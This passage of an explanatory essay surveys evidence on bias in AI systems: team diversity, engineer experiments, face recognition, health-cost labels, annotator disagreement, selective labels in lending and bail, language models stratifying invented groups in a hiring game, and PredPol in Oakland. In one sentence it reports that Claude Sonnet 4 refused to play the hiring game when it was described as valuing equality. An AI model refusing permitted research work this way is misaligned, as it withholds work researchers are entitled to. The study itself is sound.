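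Calling these teams "homogeneous" is inaccurate in one respect. Stanford HAI reports that 67% of the people who earned American master's degrees in AI software subjects in 2024 were not US residents, and that Asian students were heavily over-represented among graduates. Black and Hispanic students were under-represented at every level. The first premise is therefore true of women everywhere, but for race and nationality it depends on the group and the country.

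### Do homogeneous teams overlook harms?

Many practitioners think that diverse teams build less biased AI systems. Those in *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026) named a homogeneous team as a warning sign of a biased product, and stressed that they meant more than demographic diversity. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026), De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes interviewed 25 people from four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal, who credited diversity with helping their teams spot bias and empathise with users. These reports are first-hand, but the study had no comparison group of homogeneous teams and did not count the biases that either kind of team caught or missed.

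In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) compared 13 pairs of software engineering students that included an LGBTQ student with 14 pairs that did not. The researchers paired the 54 students at random and asked each pair to rate 24 proposed features for a bank's AI lending system from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). Eight features promoted fairness, such as considering other evidence for customers with little credit history. Eight put fairness at risk, such as giving extra scrutiny to applicants from poor neighbourhoods, and eight were neutral.

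| Average per pair | With an LGBTQ student | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Risky features rejected, out of 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Fair features given top priority, out of 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Both combined, out of 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Clear mistakes | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The mixed pairs rejected more of the risky features but promoted fewer of the fair ones, so the overall difference was 0.42 decisions out of 16. The researchers judged the sample too small for tests of statistical significance. After the sessions, they chose sexual orientation as the dimension to study because it happened to split the pairs into groups of similar size. The paper's title makes a much stronger claim than these numbers support.

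The second premise remains plausible, since people often know about problems they have faced. But nobody has measured how many harms a more diverse team would catch in a real AI product.

### An experiment with 400 engineers

Researchers can't easily tell from real products whether a team's members affect a system's bias, because teams also differ in their data and budgets. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by giving about 400 machine learning engineers the same task. Most were students in a machine learning course at a large research university, who did the task as a graded assignment, and 60 were freelancers. Overall, 71% of the engineers were men, and 52% were East Asian, 28% white, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino.

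Each engineer wrote a program to predict people's scores on a maths test from the biographical details on a job application. The engineers then used their programs to make 8.2 million predictions about 20,000 new people. The data came from an international survey in which a representative sample of adults sat the same standardised test. The researchers therefore knew everyone's actual score, something an employer with ordinary hiring records never knows. They also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for sex, much as Collier did at St George's.

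The researchers assigned the engineers at random to four groups:

| Group | Training data | Help with bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biased sample | None |
| 2 | Representative sample | None |
| 3 | Biased sample | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| 4 | Biased sample | The reminder, plus a plain-language paper on correcting for a biased sample |

An abstract of *Biased Programmers?* describes the biased sample as a "dataset of convenience" made up of people who fit common expectations about who is good at maths. Within each group, the researchers also varied the rewards for accurate predictions.

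The biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Extra work is worth more to a programmer whose data are sound, and about a third of the benefit of better data came indirectly, because engineers with a representative sample worked longer and responded more strongly to the rewards.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female engineers, minority engineers or engineers who scored low on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased programs. This is the best direct evidence against the third premise, but only about 20 of the 400 engineers were Black or Latino, or five in each group on average, so the result is weak evidence about them. The comparison between men and women is more reliable because more than 100 women took part. The researchers had also made most of the decisions that matter most in a real project, including what to predict, which data to use and how to measure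 success. A different team might have made different choices, and the experiment could not detect that.

The make-up of the team did matter in another way. Two men's programs tended to make the same errors, whereas a man's and a woman's errors were uncorrelated. If two sets of predictions have errors of equal variance σ² and correlation *ρ*, the variance of the error in their average is

σ²(1 + *ρ*) / 2

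Suppose that each engineer's predictions are typically off by 10 points. Averaging two engineers' predictions reduces the typical error to only 9.5 points if the correlation between their errors is 0.8, but to 7.1 if the correlation is zero. A mixed pair whose errors are less correlated can therefore outperform a pair of men even if all the engineers are equally accurate. But averaging does not remove an error that both engineers share. If biased data lead both of them to underestimate women by five points, so will their average.

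The press did not always distinguish between these findings. VentureBeat ran the headline *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, but the article states further down that individual engineers were about equally biased, regardless of race or sex.

The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by making them less erratic rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical paper's advice reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder. A company that gives its developers fairness guidance cannot assume that they will use it correctly.

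### Face recognition in East Asia and the West

Companies in different parts of the world build face recognition systems, which allows a test outside the laboratory. Phillips, Jiang and colleagues (2011), in *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms*, combined eight algorithms from Western countries into one system and five from East Asian countries into another. They first tested both at the strict setting that most security uses require, where a system rarely mistakes one person for another. The Western system recognised white faces more accurately than East Asian ones, and the East Asian system did the reverse. In a second test, across all levels of strictness, both systems did better on white faces, but the gap was far larger for the Western system.

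The US National Institute of Standards and Technology repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), which covered 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The rate of false positives, where an algorithm matches photographs of two different people, often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. But several algorithms from China had low rates for East Asian faces.

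So where a system is developed can affect which groups it works poorly for. The developers' own identities may not be the reason, since a Chinese company can also get Chinese photographs more easily. Without access to the training data, neither study could separate the two explanations. The experiment with the 400 engineers suggests that the data is the more likely one.

A team can choose an unrepresentative data source without being prejudiced. West and colleagues cite Labeled Faces in the Wild, a popular collection of more than 15,000 photographs, only 7% of which show Black people. Its creators took the pictures from news coverage of the early 2000s, when most of the famous and powerful people in the news were white men. Anyone who tested a system on the collection would have got a high accuracy score even if the system often failed on Black faces.

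### Choosing what to predict

Much can depend on one choice by developers, such as the choice to have a health care algorithm treat a patient's costs as a measure of need. In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained this algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital used the scores to select patients for a programme that gave people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and doctors considered the rest of the top 45%.

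The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. Among those who only just qualified automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. This was because hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Likely causes include poorer access to care and lower trust in doctors. If the programme had selected equally ill patients at equal rates, the Black share of those who qualified automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

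Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same data with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The company that made the algorithm worked with them and confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. A label that combined health and cost reduced the disparity by 84%.

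Cost is an attractive label because insurers already record it for every patient in a consistent form, whereas someone has to decide how to measure need. The study shows that such a decision can harm a group without any prejudice in the code, but it does not show whether a more diverse team would have chosen differently. It is evidence of a biased system rather than a feedback loop, because the researchers did not examine whether the algorithm's selections changed the costs used to train later versions.

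### How annotators disagree

Developers must sometimes pay people to create the labels that a system learns from. To build software that detects toxic comments, for example, a social media company needs thousands of comments that people have marked as toxic or acceptable. The software learns to reproduce the annotators' judgements, including any prejudices they share.

For *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) asked 641 people to rate a small set of posts and answer questions about their own beliefs. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, but more likely to rate harmless posts in African American English as toxic. A model trained on their labels would therefore leave up some insults to Black users and take down some harmless posts that Black users wrote.

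Developers usually settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote, which can erase a minority's view. Suppose that 80% of the people a post targets find it toxic, compared with 40% of everyone else. A panel of three annotators from the targeted group will label the post toxic 90% of the time. With one member of the group and two outsiders, the figure falls to 54%, and with three outsiders it is 35%. The dataset will record only "toxic" or "acceptable", so later users cannot tell how close the vote was.

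Pools of annotators can be very narrow. In *Rethinking Toxicity Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2025), the 16 annotators were all men from the same country, with university affiliations and some training in machine learning. *ModelCitizens* (2025), by contrast, collected 40,000 ratings of posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people, and took half of the ratings from members of the group each post was about.

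Matching annotators to groups helps only to the extent that identity predicts judgement, and recent work suggests that it often predicts it poorly. *Who and What?* (2026) divided a set of toxicity ratings in three ways and found only two annotator characteristics that had an effect every time: whether the annotator was happy to see the post, and whether they thought a moderator should remove it. Both are almost restatements of the toxicity rating, so their effect is unsurprising. No demographic trait had a consistent effect, which counts against treating one woman's labels, for example, as the view of women. This doesn't contradict Sap and colleagues, whose clearest results concerned beliefs and particular kinds of post.

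Developers also influence the labels through the question they ask. *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of how people judge the safety of AI-generated images, notes that annotators typically have to rate "harm to others" without being told who the others are. One annotator may picture the general public and another a child. Developers make further choices when they process the ratings. For its experiments, *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) converted graded ratings into yes-or-no labels by treating every score above zero as hateful or toxic, so a mild objection had the same effect as a severe one.

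### Do the missing groups stay out?

Women leave technical careers at a higher rate than men. The World Economic Forum (2025) reports that they make up more than a third of graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, but about 28% of the workforce and 12% of executives in those fields. West and colleagues blame workplaces, and reject the common explanation that too few qualified women and minorities apply. They cite unequal pay, hostile colleagues and a national study in which 20% to 50% of female students in these subjects reported harassment.

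The gender balance in computer science can shift quickly. After Carnegie Mellon University stopped requiring programming experience for its computer science course and looked for leadership experience instead, the number of women rose dramatically, with no drop in grades. In Malaysia, where many students regard computing as suitable office work for women, half of all computer science students are female.

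This evidence supports the idea that a male-dominated profession can perpetuate itself, but none of these causes involves the behaviour of an AI system, which the feedback loop requires. A biased hiring tool could contribute by rejecting women who apply for technical jobs, as Amazon's might have done if recruiters had relied on it. People might also lose interest in a technology that serves them badly. Burleigh reports survey results showing that women are 22% less likely than men to use AI regularly at work and are more worried about bias in algorithms, but these results do not show that biased products discourage anyone from pursuing a career in AI.

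The timing also counts against the fourth premise. Women's share of AI authors and inventors has hardly changed since 2010, when far fewer people had encountered an AI product. Whatever caused the imbalance predates today's systems. Biased systems may now be helping to preserve it, but no study has tested whether a fairer system would change who joins the field.

### Measuring implicit bias

Many accounts of biased AI blame implicit bias, an association that affects people's judgement without their intending or noticing it. The idea matters for feedback loops because a manager or annotator who sincerely rejects prejudice could still add bias to the data.

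The standard measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT). Ratliff and Smith (2024) report in *The Implicit Association Test* that people have completed more than 40 million IATs on the website of Project Implicit, a research organisation. In the best-known version, the participant sorts faces and words as fast as possible using two keys. In one round, white faces and pleasant words share a key, while Black faces and unpleasant words share the other. Another round reverses the pairings. A person who associates white people with pleasant things will be faster in the first round. The score is the difference between the average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of that person's times. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds in one round and 850 in the other, with a standard deviation of 300, scores 0.5. The test that Cowgill and colleagues gave their engineers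 worked the same way but covered gender and careers.

Most white Americans who take the race Implicit Association Test (IAT) show some preference for white faces. Psychologists disagree about whether this predicts how they treat people. Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues (2009) combined earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.24 between race IAT scores and behaviour towards Black people. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013) included studies the first team had left out and found a correlation of about 0.15. A still larger review, by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2019), put the average for all kinds of intergroup behaviour at about 0.1. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so these figures correspond to roughly 6%, 2% and 1% of the variation in people's behaviour.

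Individual scores are also unstable. When people take the test twice, their two scores correlate at only about 0.5, so an employer could not sensibly use it to screen out biased managers or annotators. Some critics also dispute the usual account of what the test reveals. The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter cites research by Connor and colleagues (2023), in which more than 5,000 participants responded to people who differed in several characteristics at once. The largest and most consistent bias was in favour of women, while the effects of race were less consistent.

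Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015) reply that even a weak implicit bias matters a great deal if it influences many decisions or affects the same person repeatedly. This argument is especially strong when the decisions become training data, because a bias too slight to see in any one manager's choices can show up clearly in the average of a million choices, and a threshold can then enlarge it. But a model would learn a deliberate preference just as readily, and records of past decisions rarely show which kind of bias produced them. The argument that implicit bias is a major source of biased data therefore depends on the disputed link between scores on implicit bias tests and behaviour.

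### Does bias training work?

Even if implicit bias is to blame, the evidence on training, which many companies have bought, is discouraging. Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016) tested nine short interventions on more than 6,000 people. All nine immediately reduced participants' IAT scores, but none had an effect after a delay of several hours to several days. Forscher, Lai and colleagues (2019) combined 492 studies of attempts to change implicit measures and found that the attempts often changed scores slightly, but found no sign that this led to changes in behaviour.

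Chang, Milkman and colleagues (2019) ran a field experiment with 3,016 employees of a global company. Some took a one-hour online course on bias and others took one on an unrelated subject, and the researchers tracked their workplace decisions for up to 20 weeks. The bias course changed attitudes but not behaviour among groups of employees who were initially less supportive of women. It changed some behaviour among groups who were already strongly supportive.

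These courses were for ordinary employees rather than AI developers. The closest evidence on developers comes from Cowgill's experiment, where the reminder also improved the engineers' work but did little to reduce bias.

### Language models that pass the explicit tests

Psychologists distinguish between the beliefs people state and the associations they show, and researchers have found a similar gap in language models. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, studied eight models whose developers had trained them to avoid prejudiced statements. Such models usually reject stereotypes when asked about them directly, and they do well on standard tests of bias.

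The researchers adapted the IAT into a written task. They gave a model two names, such as Julia and Ben, and a list of words about work and home, and told it to write one of the names next to each word. The score is the proportion of Ben's words that concern work plus the proportion of Julia's that concern home, minus 1. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means a complete stereotype. If Ben gets four work words and one home word, and Julia gets the reverse, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6.

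A second task tested decisions. The model wrote short profiles of two people and then assigned them different roles, such as leading a workshop on management and leading one on weddings. Bai and colleagues had the model choose between people because psychologists have found that bias shows up more clearly when people compare candidates than when they assess each one alone.

Across 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health, the models showed widespread bias in the same direction as common human prejudices. GPT-4, for instance, tended to suggest people with white-sounding names for supervisory jobs and people with African, Asian, Hispanic or Arabic names for clerical ones. The word task also predicted a model's decisions better than an older method that measures how close words are in the model's internal representation.

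The comparison with human implicit bias has limits. Nobody timed the models' responses, and a model that must attach a name to every word may respond as if it had been asked for stereotypes. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are not a guide to current models. The results do not carry over to every decision either, since Bone and colleagues' hiring test found a slight preference for women and Black candidates. One possible explanation is that developers train their models heavily on obvious cases of discrimination, such as choosing between two CVs, and much less on questions such as who should run a wedding workshop.

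## Why wrong rejections go uncorrected

Retraining could correct a biased model if the model's mistakes showed up in its results. However, a lender sees repayment only on the loans it makes, so it finds out when it has approved bad borrowers but not when it has refused good ones. A bias can therefore survive retraining even when the developers chose a sensible label and recorded it accurately.

### Missing labels and wrong labels

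The lender's records are an example of selective labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) defines the recorded label as

*Y* = *Z* × *Y*\*

In lending, *Y*\* is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would default. *Z* is 1 if the lender grants the loan and 0 if it refuses. The record matches *Y*\* when the loan is granted, but it is always 0 when the loan is refused, even if the applicant would have repaid. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) treats the true outcome as a potential outcome, meaning what would happen if the person got the favourable decision, whether or not they do.

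A biased label is a record that is wrong in a consistent direction. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* gives the example of doctors who systematically underdiagnose a disease in one group of patients. A hospital can fix some of these labels by having a specialist re-examine the old scans. A lender can't do the same for the people it refused, because it has no repayment history for them.

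One fault can turn into the other if a developer ignores *Z* and treats every 0 as a default, because each refused applicant is then falsely recorded as having defaulted. Cowgill's hiring model learned from records of this kind.

Statisticians have standard corrections for unrepresentative samples. If a lender approved only one in ten applicants of some type, the developer can count each of those borrowers ten times. But this works only if every type of applicant had some chance of approval. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls that assumption rarely reasonable. People whom human decision-makers always turn down never enter the labelled data, so there are no records of them to count more heavily, and a model can only extrapolate to them from people who are different.

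Which mistakes stay hidden depends on which decision produces an outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) describes hotlines for reports of child maltreatment, where an outcome exists only if staff decide to follow up a call. The hidden mistakes there are children whom staff wrongly left alone, whereas an unfounded suspicion has a chance of coming to light. (Police records also grow where officers look, which gives them a different pattern of error from a lender's.)

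### Why bail decisions are hard to evaluate

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used bail decisions to show that missing outcomes also make it hard to evaluate a model. An American judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail for trial. The court learns whether the defendant would return for their hearing only if the judge releases them.

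Suppose a model recommends releasing 1,000 past defendants. Judges released 800 of them, of whom 80 failed to appear, and jailed the other 200. The failure-to-appear rate under the model's recommendations could be anything from 8%, if all 200 would have appeared, to 28%, if none would have. More data of the same kind would not narrow that range.

The 200 may also differ from the 800 in ways the records don't show, so selective labels can make a model too lenient rather than too harsh. For example, a judge might release young defendants only if their parents come to court, and the records might not mention the parents. A model trained on the released defendants would learn that young people usually return, and would overestimate how often those whose parents stayed away would do so.

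Lakkaraju and colleagues addressed part of the problem by using differences in how lenient judges are. For example, suppose two judges each receive 100 defendants at random, and one releases 90 while the other releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are all known, and remove the ten that the model rates as riskiest. This leaves 80 people, the same number the strict judge released, so the researchers can compare how many in each group failed to appear. However, the method can test the model only on people whom the most lenient judge released, so it provides no evidence about defendants whom every judge would jail.

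Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, estimated that using a model for bail decisions could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. They stress that such estimates depend on an unbiased account of what would have happened under different decisions. If the estimates are right, judges were jailing some people who were safer than others they released, and could not have noticed this from ordinary court records.

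A randomised trial can reveal more. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares judges who see a model's advice with judges who don't. Because defendants are assigned at random, each arm contains about the same number of people who would return to court if released. If judges with the advice release 50 more of these people, they must have jailed about 50 fewer. The researchers can therefore measure the change in wrongful detentions without knowing which detentions were wrongful. For a model deciding alone, the trial gives only a range, but a narrower one than either arm's records would give separately.

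### A lender that never finds out

Suppose a lender earns $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $3,000 on each default. It breaks even if 75% of borrowers repay, so it lends only to applicants it believes have at least a 75% chance of repaying. It believes that 70% of people in group B would repay, when the true figure is 85%, and that 90% of people in group C would, when the true figure is 70%. It holds each belief as firmly as if it had seen 100 earlier loans to that group.

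| | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's belief | 70% repay | 90% repay |
| Truth | 85% repay | 70% repay |
| Decision | Refuse everyone | Lend to everyone |
| True average result of a loan | $400 profit | $200 loss |
| Loans needed to bring the belief to 75% | 50 | 300 |
| Loans made | 0 | 300 |

The lender's mistake about group C corrects itself. After it makes 300 loans and borrowers repay about 210, its total evidence is 300 repayments from 400 loans, or 75%. If the rate falls any further, it will stop lending to the group. Correcting the mistake costs the lender about $60,000.

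The mistake about group B is easier to correct but lasts indefinitely. Fifty loans would be enough on average to correct it, and the lender would earn about $20,000 on them, but it never lends to anyone in group B. Retraining doesn't help, because each new batch of data contains no borrowers from that group. Unjustified pessimism therefore lasts longer than unjustified optimism, even if the lender is equally willing to change its mind about both groups.

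A lender loses money both when it approves someone who defaults and when it rejects someone who would have repaid, but only the defaults appear in its accounts. D'Amour, who once advised a microlending company with this problem, points out that defaults mostly hurt the lender, while wrong rejections, which it can't observe, mostly hurt the applicants.

Wrong rejections are more likely to be corrected in practice than in the example. A rival that lends to group B will make money, and the first lender may notice. Loan officers may be inconsistent and approve a few people from the group anyway, which gives the lender evidence to learn from, as inconsistent recruiters did for Cowgill's model. A lender that considers income and savings as well as group will also approve some applicants from group B. The error lasts longest where refusals are consistent and lenders hold the same belief about the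 group.

### How bad luck can take the place of prejudice

The lender could break the loop by exploring, which here means lending to group B to find out whether its members repay. Every decision-maker who learns from results has to balance exploration against exploitation, which means choosing whatever looks best on present evidence. This lender has little reason to explore. It believes that 70% of group B would repay, so it expects to lose $200 on its first loan to the group, and any benefit would come from later loans to other people.

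The lender's low opinion of group B could come from chance rather than prejudice. Suppose a new lender has no opinion about either of two groups, both of which truly repay 85% of the time. It makes ten trial loans to each and then drops any group in which fewer than 75% repaid. The chance that seven or fewer of a group's ten borrowers repay is 18%, so there is a 29% chance that the lender drops exactly one of the two groups. If a group instead repays unusually well at first, the lender keeps lending to it and its average drifts back towards 85%. A dropped group gets no more loans, so its low average is never corrected, as in Hedden and Raghavan's simulation. With 50 trial loans per group, the chance of wrongly dropping a given group falls to 3%.

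Psychologists have proposed that people form stereotypes in a similar way. In *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration*, Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2022) argue that people can come to see differences between groups where none exist, just by making individually sensible choices.

### A hiring game with invented groups

In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do the same, using a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player is a consultant who recommends candidates for jobs in a fictional city, whose residents belong to four invented groups: the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills a vacancy from four applicants, one from each group. The player learns at once whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if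 it did. The 20 jobs fall into four types according to how much warmth and competence people associate with them. Doctors, for example, are high in both, and janitors are low in both.

Every candidate has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this. The names are invented so that existing prejudice won't affect the choices.

The main measure is the stratification index, which captures how far each group ends up in its own type of job. For each group, the researchers take the share *p* of its hires that went to each type of job and calculate the entropy, a measure of how evenly they are spread:

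*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

The index is 2 minus the average entropy of the four groups, averaged over many games. A group's entropy is 2 if its hires are spread evenly over the four types of job, 1 if they are split equally between two types, and 0 if they are all in one type. An index of 0 therefore means that every group is spread evenly, and an index of 2 means that every group works in only one type of job. Random hiring scores 0.25 rather than 0 because about ten hires per group will rarely be spread perfectly evenly.

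| Player | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random hiring | 0.25 |
| People (200 participants) | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, reasoning before it answers | 0.89 |
| Average of leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Each model played 30 games in each condition. The models sorted the groups into separate jobs far more strictly than people did, though people's sorting was also well above chance. These scores come from models that are no longer the latest. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* lists GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as the newest models in the study. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that o3 had the most extreme result of the 15 models tested.

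The game is a small feedback loop, even though nobody retrains the model. The record of earlier hires stays in the conversation, and the model's choices determine which results it contains.

To check that the models had no prior bias about the invented names, Wu and colleagues measured how much each group's jobs changed from one game to the next. A score of 0 would mean that a group got the same mix of jobs every time. The models averaged 0.52 and people 0.47, so a group that mostly got jobs as doctors in one game might get jobs as janitors in another. Early luck explains this variation better than a fixed stereotype does.

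Claude Sonnet 4 may be an exception. When it answered directly, its score was only 0.30. In a separate test of first choices, where it had no results to learn from, its stratification index was 0.23. Random choices spread across the groups would score about 0.02 over the 400 hires in that test, so its first choices showed some pattern, and part of its very high stratification may reflect preferences it had before the game began. Wu and colleagues regard 0.23 as low because random hiring scores 0.25, but that baseline comes from games of 40 hires.

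### Why newer models stratified more

In every family of models that Wu and colleagues compared, newer and larger versions stratified more. Claude Sonnet 4's stratification score was more than eight times that of the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. But newer and larger versions tended to look fairer on BBQ, a standard test for stereotypes in answers to single questions. Models that looked fairer on BBQ tended to stratify more in the game, so a developer who relied on BBQ would have chosen the wrong model for this task.

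The researchers attribute this to stronger models drawing more precise inferences from past results. If a Tufa has succeeded as a doctor, hiring another Tufa as a doctor is a reasonable bet. Claude 3 Haiku scored no higher than random hiring would, which suggests that it made little use of past results and may have been fair only because it learned poorly.

Sorting the groups also doesn't lower the player's expected score. Since every candidate has the same 90% chance of success, a player who always hires Tufas as doctors can expect 36 points out of 40, the same as a player who rotates between the groups. The models were not failing at the task the researchers had set. Sorting harms the groups that never get the better jobs, but the score doesn't measure that harm.

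### Attempts to reduce the sorting

Wu and colleagues tried changing the model's settings, the game and the instructions.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Reasoning before each answer | Usually a small fall, often not statistically significant |
| More randomness in the model's word choice | No significant fall in three of four models; Qwen 2.5 72B fell to 0.91 |
| Placing refugees or military conscripts, with no points | Average index still 1.13 for refugees and 1.26 for conscripts |
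| A set-up for AI agents that use tools | 1.11 for GPT-4o and 1.42 for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| A 10% chance of success instead of 90% | GPT-4o came close to random hiring |
| Chances of success from 6% to 87%, based on GPT-4o's own estimates | 0.82 for GPT-4o, or 0.60 with reasoning |
| Adding refugees' age and education | Average fall of 0.70 |
| Adding refugees' hair colour and tattoo shape | Average fall of 0.42 |
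| Appeals to fairness, equality or diversity | Some falls, but much smaller than with a bonus |
| A bonus for variety | Almost all models fell below random hiring |

The effect of the success rate fits the explanation about exploration. When 90% of hires succeed, the first group a player tries for a job usually does well, so the player has no reason to try another. When 90% fail, the player keeps trying other groups.

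Extra information helped because it gave the models other ways to explain a success or failure. A refugee might settle badly because of poor schooling rather than ethnicity. Details relevant to settling in a new city helped more than tattoos did, but Gemini and Claude still had an index of about 0.6 in some versions with the relevant details.

The researchers appealed to the model by asking it to be fair, describing it as an assistant that values equality, or describing the city as one that values diversity. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play at all when it was described as valuing equality.

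The bonus worked far better. For each hire, the model received an extra

1 / (1 + *n*)

points, where *n* is the number of people from the same group it had already hired for that type of job. The first Tufa in a type of job earned an extra point, as much as a successful hire, while the second earned half a point and the third a third. Nearly every model then spread the groups more evenly than both random hiring and people who had the same bonus. Gemini remained biased.

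A model can collect all of this bonus, which Wu and colleagues describe as a reward for exploration, by rotating between the groups and ignoring every result. The experiment therefore shows that models follow a measurable goal better than a general appeal, not that they discovered the groups were equal. In a version where each group was suited to a different type of job, the bonus lowered the number of successful hires.

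The researchers also tested whether models could find real differences without the bonus. Each group had a 90% chance of success in its best type of job and 75% in its worst. After 40 rounds, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash named the best group for a job 26% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds made no significant difference. The task would be hard for any player, since 40 rounds allow only ten hires for each type of job, or two or three from each group. Still, the results mean that a model's confident sorting of groups into jobs is not evidence of a real difference between them.

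### How far the game resembles real hiring

Players in the game learn immediately, and with certainty, whether each hire was good, while an employer may wait a year for a vague appraisal. Slow feedback would give a model fewer early results to overinterpret, but it would also delay any correction. Waiting for feedback could also change the gap between people and models in the hiring game. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) had people and algorithms predict which defendants would reoffend. The algorithms' advantage was especially large when people did not receive immediate feedback. These results don't show which way the gap in the hiring game would change.

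The loop also depends on memory. A model that scores each CV in a separate conversation carries nothing over from the last applicant, so it can't build up a stereotype in this way unless its developers later retrain it on the results. An agent that keeps notes on past hires could build one up without retraining. Stratification still occurred with the agent set-up in the experiment, though this was within a 40-round game.

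Real applications contain much more than a group name, and the refugee experiment suggests that relevant details would weaken the effect. Real recruiters also don't receive exactly one applicant from each group for every vacancy. The game is good evidence that a language model can develop a bias from chance results alone, but its scores are not estimates of how strongly a deployed hiring system would discriminate.

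Real groups also come with existing stereotypes. When Wu and colleagues replaced the invented groups with white, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates, and used jobs stereotypically associated with each, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 1.21 and 1.52. The same groups tended to get the same jobs in every game, which suggests that the pattern came mostly from stereotypes already in the models. The results of the hires could do little to correct it, because a candidate hired to fit a stereotype succeeded 90% of the time and there was rarely evidence of how anyone else would have done.

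## Predictive policing as a worked case

Police who stay away from a neighbourhood still hear about some of its crime because residents call them, whereas a lender that refuses everyone in a group gets no further evidence about that group. Researchers separate incidents reported by residents from incidents discovered by officers on patrol, because only discovered incidents depend directly on where officers patrol.

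Predictive policing uses statistical forecasts to choose where officers go or whom they watch. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* (2026) distinguishes place-based tools, which forecast locations, from person-based tools, which forecast individuals. Outside researchers have been able to study feedback in PredPol, a place-based tool, because its makers published the algorithm.

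PredPol divides a city into boxes 500 feet square and forecasts a crime rate for each one. The formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks:

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum has one term for each past incident, where *tᵢ* is the time of the incident. Each incident immediately raises the forecast by θω, and the increase then decays exponentially at rate ω. If ω is 0.1 per day, the increase halves about every seven days. Officers receive a map of the boxes with the highest forecasts.

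The formula doesn't use race or any information about the people who live in a box. But it counts only incidents in the police records, so an officer who discovers a crime in a box directly raises that box's forecast.

### The Oakland simulation

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested what PredPol's algorithm would have done in Oakland, California, which did not use it. They chose drug offences because drug use can be estimated from a public health survey instead of police data. Most crimes have no such measure at the neighbourhood level.

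Whitcher explains in *Quantifying Injustice* how they estimated drug use across the city. They started with a synthetic population, a list of invented residents who match the census in sex, age, race, household income and home location. They used the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health to calculate the chance that a person with each profile had used illegal drugs in the past year, then randomly labelled each invented resident a user or non-user according to that chance. The estimated rate of drug use was nearly uniform across the city, so the areas with the most users were those with the most people.

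In the police records for 2010, however, drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records to produce a forecast for every day of 2011. It flagged the neighbourhoods that already dominated the records. Under these forecasts, Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across all three groups.

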